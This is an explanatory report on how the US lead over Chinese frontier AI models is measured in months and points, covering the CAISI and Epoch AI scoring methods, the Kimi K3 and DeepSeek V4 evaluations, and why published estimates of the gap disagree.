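# Estimates of the US lead over Chinese frontier AI and their policy effects

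## What does it mean to say that Chinese AI is some months behind?

The United States and China produce nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the gap between them is usually described as the number of months Chinese AI is behind. Most estimates circulating in 2026 fall between four and nine months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has put the American lead at six to nine months. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia and wants to sell more chips in China, has spoken of "nanoseconds". Both remarks appear in *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that thinks the US has room to slow down.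 The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the facts, but a good part of the difference comes from people measuring different things.

### The models and their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model can drop off the frontier when better ones appear. In late 2026 the American frontier models come mainly from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also competing. Their Chinese rivals include large technology firms such as Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi (MiMo), and younger AI specialists such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai (GLM).

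Comparisons of American and Chinese models rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming and maths problems, with a rule for scoring the answers. Testing organisations often combine many benchmarks into one index. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring every past model with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was written.

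Training sets the values of a model's parameters, or weights, which can number in the trillions. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these values, and anyone can then download the model and run it, though the largest ones need more hardware than most people have. The files of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration that Mozilla lists for serving it calls for 64 or more specialised chips. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers use it over the internet. Epoch AI points out that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, which is why writers often quote a comparison of open and closed models as if it compared China with the United States.

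Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers everywhere do it to some extent, but Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese companies of sending their models huge numbers of queries to collect the reasoning. In April 2026 the White House described the practice as "industrial scale". Beijing calls the accusations baseless, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

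Export controls are the US rules that limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked Chinese purchases of the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Since December 2024 American rules have also covered the fast memory that AI chips need. The rules long allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced AI chips in data centres abroad, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. Tom's Hardware reports that by late November 2026 the US Department of Commerce had tightened the rules on these rentals too.

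### Three gaps between the same two models

"Months behind" most often refers to the lag, or backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the US frontier had the capability that the best Chinese model has now. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's US frontier. Any figure for it is a forecast, since it depends on what happens to chips, talent and research methods in the meantime. The score gap is the difference between the best American and the best Chinese result on one test or index, measured in points or per cent rather than time.

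An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose American and Chinese developers release the following models over a year and a half, and each model gets a score on the same open-ended test.

| Month | American model's score | Chinese model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | |
| 4 | 100 | |
| 6 | | 85 |
| 8 | 102 | |
| 12 | 116 | 94 |
| 16 | 122 | |
| 18 | | 109 |

In month 18 the best American model scores 122 and the best Chinese model scores 109, a gap of 13 points. The lag is the time since the best American score was 109. That score rose from 102 in month 8 to 116 in month 12, so interpolation puts it at 109 in month 10, which gives a lag of eight months. The forward-looking gap is the time until a Chinese model reaches 122, which depends on how fast Chinese scores rise. They rose by two points a month between month 6 and month 18, and at that pace a Chinese model would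 reach 122 in six and a half months. If a chip shortage halved the pace, it would take thirteen months.

If an American company then releases a model that scores 150 in month 18, the score gap jumps to 41 points, and at the old pace the forward-looking gap grows to more than twenty months. The lag stays at eight months because the date on which the Americans passed 109 has not changed. The lag doesn't depend on how far the leader has advanced since passing the follower's current level, so it can stay the same even when the leader has just pulled sharply ahead.

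Real measurements diverge in the same way. Over the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score derived from many benchmarks. The open-weight model trailed by an average of 8 points and four months. The average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to score higher than the model it was catching up with, and stopped counting results that were too close to call.

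### Counting from steps

The example split the difference between month 8 and month 12 for convenience, but no American model in it scored 109. The real frontier also moves in steps, because developers release models weeks or months apart. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) describes three ways to handle this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

One can measure the lag from the release of the nearest American model that scores below the Chinese one. In the table, that is the model with 102 points from month 8, which gives a lag of ten months. This overstates the lag, since the Chinese model is better than the one it is matched with. Counting from the nearest American model above, the one with 116 points from month 12, gives six months and understates the lag. The two estimates differ by the time between the two American releases, here four months. The range is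 narrow when American companies release often, but after a long gap between releases it can be so wide that it rules out few estimates.

The remaining method fits a trend line to each country's models instead of comparing individual releases. For the American scores in the table, the best-fitting straight line starts at 90 in month 0 and rises by two points a month. The Chinese line rises at the same pace but would have been at 72 in month 0. It reaches 108 in month 18, and the American line reached that level in month 9, so the lag is nine months.

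Scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both countries alike and can show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But trend lines smooth over real changes of pace. If the jump from 94 to 109 in the example reflects a lasting improvement in how Chinese companies train models, nine months overstates the gap, but only later releases can show whether the improvement lasts. The estimate also depends on the type of line, since fitting a curve instead of a straight line to the same points would give a different answer.

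Kimi K3's estimated lag depends on how it is measured. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026, and scaling01 computed a preliminary ECI score that put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March. The lag is 4.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro, 5.3 months counting from GPT-5.3-Codex, and 6.1 months using the fitted trend lines. The trend estimate is longer than the other two, as would happen if K3 were better than expected from earlier Chinese models.

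The same analyst also forecast that, if the Chinese trend continued, a Chinese model as good as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026, would arrive around 7 March 2027. Scaling01 calls this a forward-looking gap of eleven months, counted from the release of Mythos. Counted from July 2026, the same forecast gives a gap of between seven and eight months. Both ways of counting are defensible, but readers can't tell which one was used unless the figure is given with its starting date.

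Timing also distorts the lag, which grows by a day every day between Chinese releases and then drops all at once. In the table, counting from the nearest American model above, it is fourteen months just before the Chinese release in month 18 and six months just after. Public interest in the number peaks right when it drops. For example, scaling01's article on K3 opens with results from the first day of testing. Epoch calculates the gap for each day and averages the results. Its seven-month average is therefore steadier but slower to change, and a reader can learn little from it about any particular week.

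### A lead in what?

These estimates compare the capability of released models, but companies do not release everything they have. Anthropic's own staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says that American companies often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the American lead. That correction is a personal estimate and hard to check from outside, but its direction is plausible.

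The size of the gap also depends on which capability is measured. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scores as well on tests of hacking and computer security as the closed frontier did six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware repeated the figure as a gap "in intelligence". A model may match the frontier in writing code and trail it badly in mathematics, as K3 roughly did in July.

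People also confuse the capability lead with other leads, which do not all favor the same country. The US advantage in computing power is far larger than a few months would suggest. According to ChinaTalk, the leading US developers can use about sixteen times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. The advantage in chip manufacturing is larger still, with the US making about fifty times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours.

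China leads on price. GLM-5.2 came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on a test of command-line work, at less than a fifth of the cost per test, according to Mozilla figures from September 2026 summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models. Its adoption figures are mixed. Chinese open-weight models were seven of the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models. But closed models took 96 per cent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The two periods are a year apart, so the comparison is loose, but cheap models can easily be heavily used and still bring in little revenue.

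Electricity, talent and data come up in the same arguments. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and commentators cite this as a reason to expect it to win. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of that power and that no amount of it replaces missing chips. Qian thinks such advantages lead people to believe that China is catching up, although the capability measurements do not support this. That seems right for the next year or two, while chips are scarce. The argument is weaker on the question of who will gain most from AI. The lag does not measure that, and a country that uses a slightly worse model everywhere might do better than one that uses the best model in a few places.

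### How much time there is

Governments care about the number because they want to know how much time they have. Sacks concluded that "every month counts", which is an argument for racing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, treats the lead as the limit on how much democracies can slow their own AI development for safety before Chinese projects overtake them. Regulators face a milder version of this trade-off, since a rule that delays American models by two months looks acceptable if the lead is nine months but reckless if it is three. For diplomats, the lead affects whether an agreement with Beijing is urgent and which side has more to lose by waiting.

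An estimate of the lag is useful to security planners whether or not the US and China are in a race. If the lag is six months and Chinese companies publish their models' weights, anyone with enough hardware may be able to do what an American model can do today, including breaking into computers, half a year later and without the American company's safeguards. In June 2026, as leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would sharply accelerate cyber threats within months, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) listed China's progress towards the frontier among the biggest unknowns in AI security.

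None of these users has settled how long a lead would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody had a clear answer. Most of these users would also need the forward-looking gap, since they are planning for what Chinese developers will be able to do. The published figures are mostly lags, which measure the past, so a minister who hears "seven months behind" cannot assume there are seven months to spare.

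## How are test scores turned into a lag in months?

Turning test scores into a lag in months requires a scale that outlasts individual benchmarks. Once the best models solve nearly everything on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, so testers write harder ones. As a result, a model from 2023 may have no informative test in common with a model from 2026. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, both build a longer-lasting scale with item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together.

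### Ability and difficulty

CAISI (2026) set out its version on 1 May 2026, in an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Models play the part of students and benchmark tasks the part of exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between the two:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

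The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. If its ability is 1 higher, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it is 3 higher, 95 per cent. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because each task is described by a single number, its difficulty. CAISI preferred it to more elaborate versions because it is simple and predicts results well.

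CAISI cannot directly observe a model's ability (θ) or a task's difficulty (δ). It has a grid showing whether each model solved each task, and software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results. The software must estimate both together because a task's difficulty is inferred from the ability of the models that fail it, and a model's ability from the tasks it solves.

The one-parameter model gives two AI models the same ability if they attempt the same equally weighted tasks and solve the same number, even if one of them solved harder tasks. Difficulty matters when models have attempted different tasks, because solving half of a hard set takes more ability than solving half of an easy one. The scale's zero point is arbitrary because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so only differences between models' abilities are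 meaningful.

CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain, so that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks doesn't outweigh one with a few dozen. In its test of V4 on nine benchmarks, each of the three maths contests therefore counted for a fifteenth of the total, and the only cyber benchmark counted for a fifth.

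### Two published scores as odds

CAISI reports abilities on a scale modelled on Elo, the rating system of competitive chess. A lead of 200 points on this scale about triples the odds of solving a given task. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 75 per cent chance means odds of 3 to 1. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute, gives the equivalent rule that 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

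CAISI's score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 1260, and its score for V4 is 800. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of V4. On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, and GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 999, is 199 points ahead of V4, which makes its odds about three times as good. The predicted chances look like this:

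| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The same 460-point difference produces a gap of 51 percentage points on a hard task and 9 on an easy one. A score gap on a single benchmark therefore depends on how hard the benchmark is for the two models, and it does not correspond to a fixed number of months.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

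CAISI ran V4 itself on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its setup, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some benchmarks have the model work as an agent, running commands, reading the results and trying again. For these, CAISI used one standard agent program and set a budget of one million weighted tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. A model that needs more text to reach a solution can fail because it runs out of tokens. CAISI suspects that its budgets and agent program are why its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than those of other testers.

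| Benchmark | Content | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 hard hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting command-line tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
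| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | Elo-style scale | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

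Two of the nine are held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, so developers cannot have trained on them. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The ARC Prize Foundation also keeps the ARC-AGI-2 questions private, although a few outside parties may have seen them. One entry is partly an estimate because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and used the fitted model to fill in the rest.

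V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths contests and on FrontierScience, came within a percentage point of it on GPQA-Diamond, and trailed by 5 percentage points on SWE-Bench. Most of the 199-point deficit in overall score must therefore come from the other three benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where V4 trailed by 14 to 17 percentage points. CAISI gives those three half of the total weight across the nine benchmarks. The table slightly simplifies the overall score, since CAISI fitted its chart of progress over time to 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

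DeepSeek's technical report had shown a smaller lag, with V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which would rule out picking tests after seeing which ones V4 failed. Five equally weighted domains may still not be the right definition of capability. The difference between the two results also depends partly on tests, including PortBench, that only the government and a few others can inspect or rerun. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers the chip export rules, but none of this is evidence of bias.

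CAISI also compared V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was about as good on public benchmarks and not much more expensive per token. On tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. These costs do not affect the lag, because a solved task counts the same in IRT whatever it cost.

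### From points to months

With every model on one scale, CAISI plots the scores against release dates. It fits a trend line to each country's frontier models by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, about eight months. Comparing two models directly gives the same lag, since V4 scores about the same as GPT-5 and came out in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release in August 2025.

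CAISI does not list a score for GPT-5, but if it was near V4's 800, the American frontier gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That is about 54 points a month, which would triple the odds of solving a given task in under four months. At this pace, the 28-point margin of error on V4's score equals about two weeks of progress. The margin accounts for noise in the test results but not for the choice of tests, which can change the estimated lag by months.

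The lag is the horizontal distance between the two trend lines, so it is a single number only if the lines are parallel. If the American line is steeper, the lag is longer at high scores than at low ones, and it grows as both trends continue. An estimate such as "eight months behind" is then incomplete without a date or a score.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index differs

The ECI starts from each model's overall result on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

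expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50 per cent. α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. CAISI's statistical model has no equivalent of α because it assumes that all tasks separate strong from weak models equally sharply.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

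A benchmark's slope determines how many months of lag a given gap in percentage scores represents. Near the middle of the range, ten percentage points correspond to about five ECI points on WeirdML and two on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the American frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. At that rate, a gap of ten percentage points amounts to more than four months on WeirdML and less than two on ARC-AGI.

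The ECI can also be calculated when results are missing. As of June 2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, and few models have taken most of them. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common, but the fit links them through models from the years between, which took both old and new tests. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near 0 or 100 per cent are poor measures of ability. The results come from Epoch's own runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch acknowledges that developers may choose which results they report. It also sees some evidence that open-weight models are more heavily tuned to benchmarks. If so, the gap would be larger than the index shows.

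Epoch chose an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It reports every other model relative to those two, with a 90 per cent interval. The research behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), received funding from Google DeepMind and had co-authors from its safety team, although Epoch AI's *Overview* says that Epoch alone owns the index.

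Because Epoch fits all the models together, a new result can change old scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6 points in the table behind Epoch's US–China comparison, which ends in December 2025, and 146.5 in a table from late May 2026. GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.7 over the same period, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at 149.9. DeepSeek's 1.9-point rise equals about a month and a half of progress at the frontier's usual pace. A lag computed from trend lines can therefore change by weeks even when no new model is released.

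### Epoch's series since 2023

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen months, and the 2025 scores show how the lag can vary that much.

The 25 July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0 in March) and OpenAI's o3 (146.8 in April). The lag in late July, counted from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was four months. Later Chinese flagships did no better: Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1 in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 144.6 in December. By the end of the year, the same calculation gives a lag of more than nine months. The later refit raised DeepSeek-V3.2 to 146.5, but this hardly changes the lag because the model still falls between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

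As of 30 November 2026, Epoch AI had not revised the text of its US–China comparison. Its closest later figure, from 29 May 2026, is a gap of four months and 8 points between open-weight and closed models. In October 2025 it had put that gap at three months and 7 points.

The May figure's 8-point gap seems too large for a four-month lag, since 8 points are worth about seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI itself compares the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The mismatch arises mainly because Epoch's four-month average counts statistical ties as catching up. Its stricter average is six months, close to what the 8 points would suggest. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model of that spring, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, so its lag was at least five months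 if one takes the scores at face value.

### Kimi K3, step by step

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared a day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. No official estimate in months was available that week or the next. UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July, but they covered only hacking ability and gave no lag in months. Their overall score for K3 had a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it rested on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. The quickest calculation came from scaling01 and relied on many assumptions because the model was only a few days old.

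Epoch had not yet published an ECI for K3, so scaling01 estimated one from K3's score on Artificial Analysis's index, which rises and falls with the ECI. A straight line fits the relationship badly because the index runs from 0 to 100 while the ECI has no ceiling. scaling01 therefore first converted the index scores with the logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), which is the logarithm of the odds and the inverse of the function σ. This reduced the average error by 37 per cent and produced an estimated ECI of 158.3, with an 80 per cent interval from 154.5 to 162.0.

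Epoch's first results for K3 came out while scaling01 was still writing. Those results and Moonshot's own figures covered mathematics, science questions, factual recall, chess puzzles and agent tasks, which was enough to compute a provisional ECI directly. It was 155.5, nearly three points below the first estimate, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. K3 was weak in mathematics. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in Epoch's FrontierMath test, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent.

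K3's score of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Interpolation gives almost exactly 5.3 months because K3 scored much closer to GPT-5.3-Codex, the older model. The range leaves out the uncertainty in K3's own score. On Epoch's scores from May, the low end of K3's interval would match GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of seven months. The high end would match GPT-5.5, from April 2026, a lag of less than three months. Roughly three to seven months is therefore a better estimate from the same data.

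The trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months on the ECI and showed no sign of Chinese models ever overtaking American ones. The same method applied to the Artificial Analysis index gave a lag of under three months, with Chinese models projected to overtake in late 2027. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi put the lag at four months or more, with a best guess of six, and added that "the months are denser now". The ECI supports that remark, since Epoch found that models without the reasoning technique improved by only 6 points a year. At that pace, an 8-point gap would have meant a lag of sixteen months, compared with seven at the current pace.

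The forward-looking gap of eleven months also required an estimated ECI for Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had published only a score on its own variant of the index. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's page *Epoch AI*, this variant draws mostly on internal benchmarks, has little overlap with the public data and is not directly comparable with Epoch's scores. Scaling01 nevertheless converted the score to an ECI of 161, with an interval from 158 to 166, and two other conversions were within a point of 161.

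The 90 per cent band around the forecast date of 7 March 2027 runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, but it doesn't account for uncertainty in the score of 161. At scaling01's rate of 13.8 points a year for Moonshot, a true score of 158 would make the date more than two and a half months earlier, and a score of 166 would make it more than four months later. The date is also earlier with a separate trend line for each company instead of one for the whole country. Moonshot and Zhipu then both reach 161 in the last days of December 2026, less than nine months after the Mythos announcement. These are one analyst's projections from a few days of data, and scaling01 warned that K3's score could still change as more results came in.

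## Why do estimates made within weeks of each other disagree?

In spring 2026 Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report on the field, put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, a difference of 39 points on the ranking site Arena. Stanford called the gap effectively closed. A few weeks later, on 1 May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Similarly, on 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, reported a record-low gap of 3 per cent, and on 1 December 80,000 Hours put the lag at six and a half months.

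Estimates given in the same unit also disagreed. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap was "approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The newsletter writer thezvi guessed a gap of six months for the same model.

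### What a gap of 3 per cent means

Stanford and Bloomberg report percentage gaps in scores, while CAISI reports a lag of eight months, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. But most readers will take "3 per cent" to mean a tie, even though the difference in ability can be large.

Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to their request, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings. As on CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 39-point lead therefore means odds of 10^(39/400), or 1.25 to 1, so the American model should win about 56 of every 100 votes. The 2.7 per cent gap is harder to interpret, because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the predicted votes would stay the same but the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent.

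People often can't choose between two correct answers, so votes understate differences in ability. Suppose voters pick the model that solved their task when only one did, and otherwise choose at random. The better model's share of the votes is then 50 per cent plus half the difference between the two success rates, so a share of 56 per cent means a difference of about 11 percentage points. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 are 460 points apart on CAISI's scale. With that gap, if V4 solved 88 per cent of a set of tasks, GPT-5.5 would solve 99 per cent, which is a difference of 11 percentage points. On tasks that V4 solves half the time, the two models would be about 160 Arena points apart.

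The calculation is only an illustration, because real voters also reward tone and layout, and Stanford compared earlier models than CAISI did. Still, two models can be eight months apart and look nearly equal to people who ask them easy questions.

Bloomberg's figure comes from LiveBench, which scores models from 0 to 100 on a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, the analyst Robert Lea compared DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, at 81.1, with the best Anthropic model, at 83.4. He put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, and argued that the trend cast doubt on long-term American supremacy. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

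The gap between two models' scores shrinks as both approach the maximum. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's model fell 16.6 points short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14 per cent larger. If Anthropic's model had scored 98, the same 2.3-point gap would have made DeepSeek's shortfall more than twice as large as Anthropic's. Scores that converge from month to month may therefore reflect a test with few hard questions left.

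The ceiling explains only part of the disagreement. Epoch AI's formula can correct for it if one knows how steeply a test's scores rise with ability. With the slopes Epoch gives for its two example benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the gap between LiveBench scores of 81.1 and 83.4 equals three to seven weeks of progress at the frontier's usual pace. LiveBench's slope may be gentler, which would lengthen the gap, but it would have to be much gentler for the gap to reach six months. Most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from what the tests contain.

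Score gaps also vary with how analysts combine the tests. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, applied three metrics to data on 447 models in March and found an American lead of 1.4 to 6.8 per cent, depending on the metric.

### Which tests count, and for how much

The choice of index changed the estimated lag for DeepSeek V4 from eight months to about two. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published the day before CAISI's evaluation, gave V4 52 points and the leader, GPT-5.5, 60. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the analyst yaroslavvb found that the earliest closed model to reach V4's level on that index was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, which gives a lag of 2.2 months.

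Kimi K3's lag also depended on the index. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives its July score on Artificial Analysis's index as 57, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That put K3 between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. The analyst scaling01 interpolated between the two and got a lag of about one and a half months, but the same analyst's provisional ECI score for K3 implied a lag of about five months.

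The Artificial Analysis index and the ECI weight skills differently. scaling01 calculates that agent work and short programming tasks make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and objects that the company sets the weights by hand and ignores how difficult each test is. It therefore considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but not of general capability. The ECI relies less on such choices because it estimates each test's difficulty and slope from the scores.

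The ECI is therefore the better basis for estimating a lag, but it still depends on which benchmark results go into it. scaling01's provisional ECI for K3 used nine sets of results. Three were in mathematics, where K3 is weak, and only two covered agent work, where it is strong. Of the other four, three mostly tested knowledge and one consisted of chess puzzles. A different set of nine would have given a different lag, and the uncertainty interval around K3's score doesn't reflect that choice.

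Weights also change over time. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 in April and 44 in July, and V4 fell from 52 to 44, apparently because the company had revised the index in between. Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro scored 47 in late November, ten points below K3's score in July, while the gap to the leading American model grew from 3 points to 18. Tom's Hardware attributes this both to stronger American models and to new tests on which Chinese models did worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. The published totals don't show how much each contributed, so index scores from different months shouldn't go into the same trend without checking the method.

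### Public tests and held-out tests

Developers choose which results to publish when they launch a model. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 were for vision or agent work, and none were for hacking, long documents or serious mathematics. The selection favours K3, even if all the scores are accurate.

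DeepSeek V4 lagged by two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and by eight months on CAISI's. A rough way to check how much CAISI's two held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, matter is to average the percentages, weighting each domain equally as CAISI does, and then recalculate the average without some of the tests.

| Benchmarks counted | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
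| All nine | 63% | 71% | 83% |
| Without the two held-out tests | 71% | 75% | 84% |
| Without the held-out tests and the hacking test | 84% | 85% | 89% |

These averages are cruder than CAISI's ability scores, and some of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, but they support DeepSeek's claim to match Opus 4.6 on the public tests of science, mathematics and software repair.

CAISI's results give only weak support to the suspicion that DeepSeek trained V4 on public test questions, which would make its scores drop on unseen ones. If this were the main cause of the disagreement, V4 should do worse on private tests than American models that match it on public ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored within a percentage point of V4 on SWE-Bench Verified, the public software test, yet V4 scored 3 points higher on PortBench, a private one. V4 also scored far below Opus 4.6 on the hacking benchmark, even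 though CAISI built that benchmark from challenges on a public training platform. V4 may have more trouble with unfamiliar tasks or long ones with many steps, which are less common in public benchmarks. Both V4 and GPT-5.4 mini may also have benefited from training on public tests.

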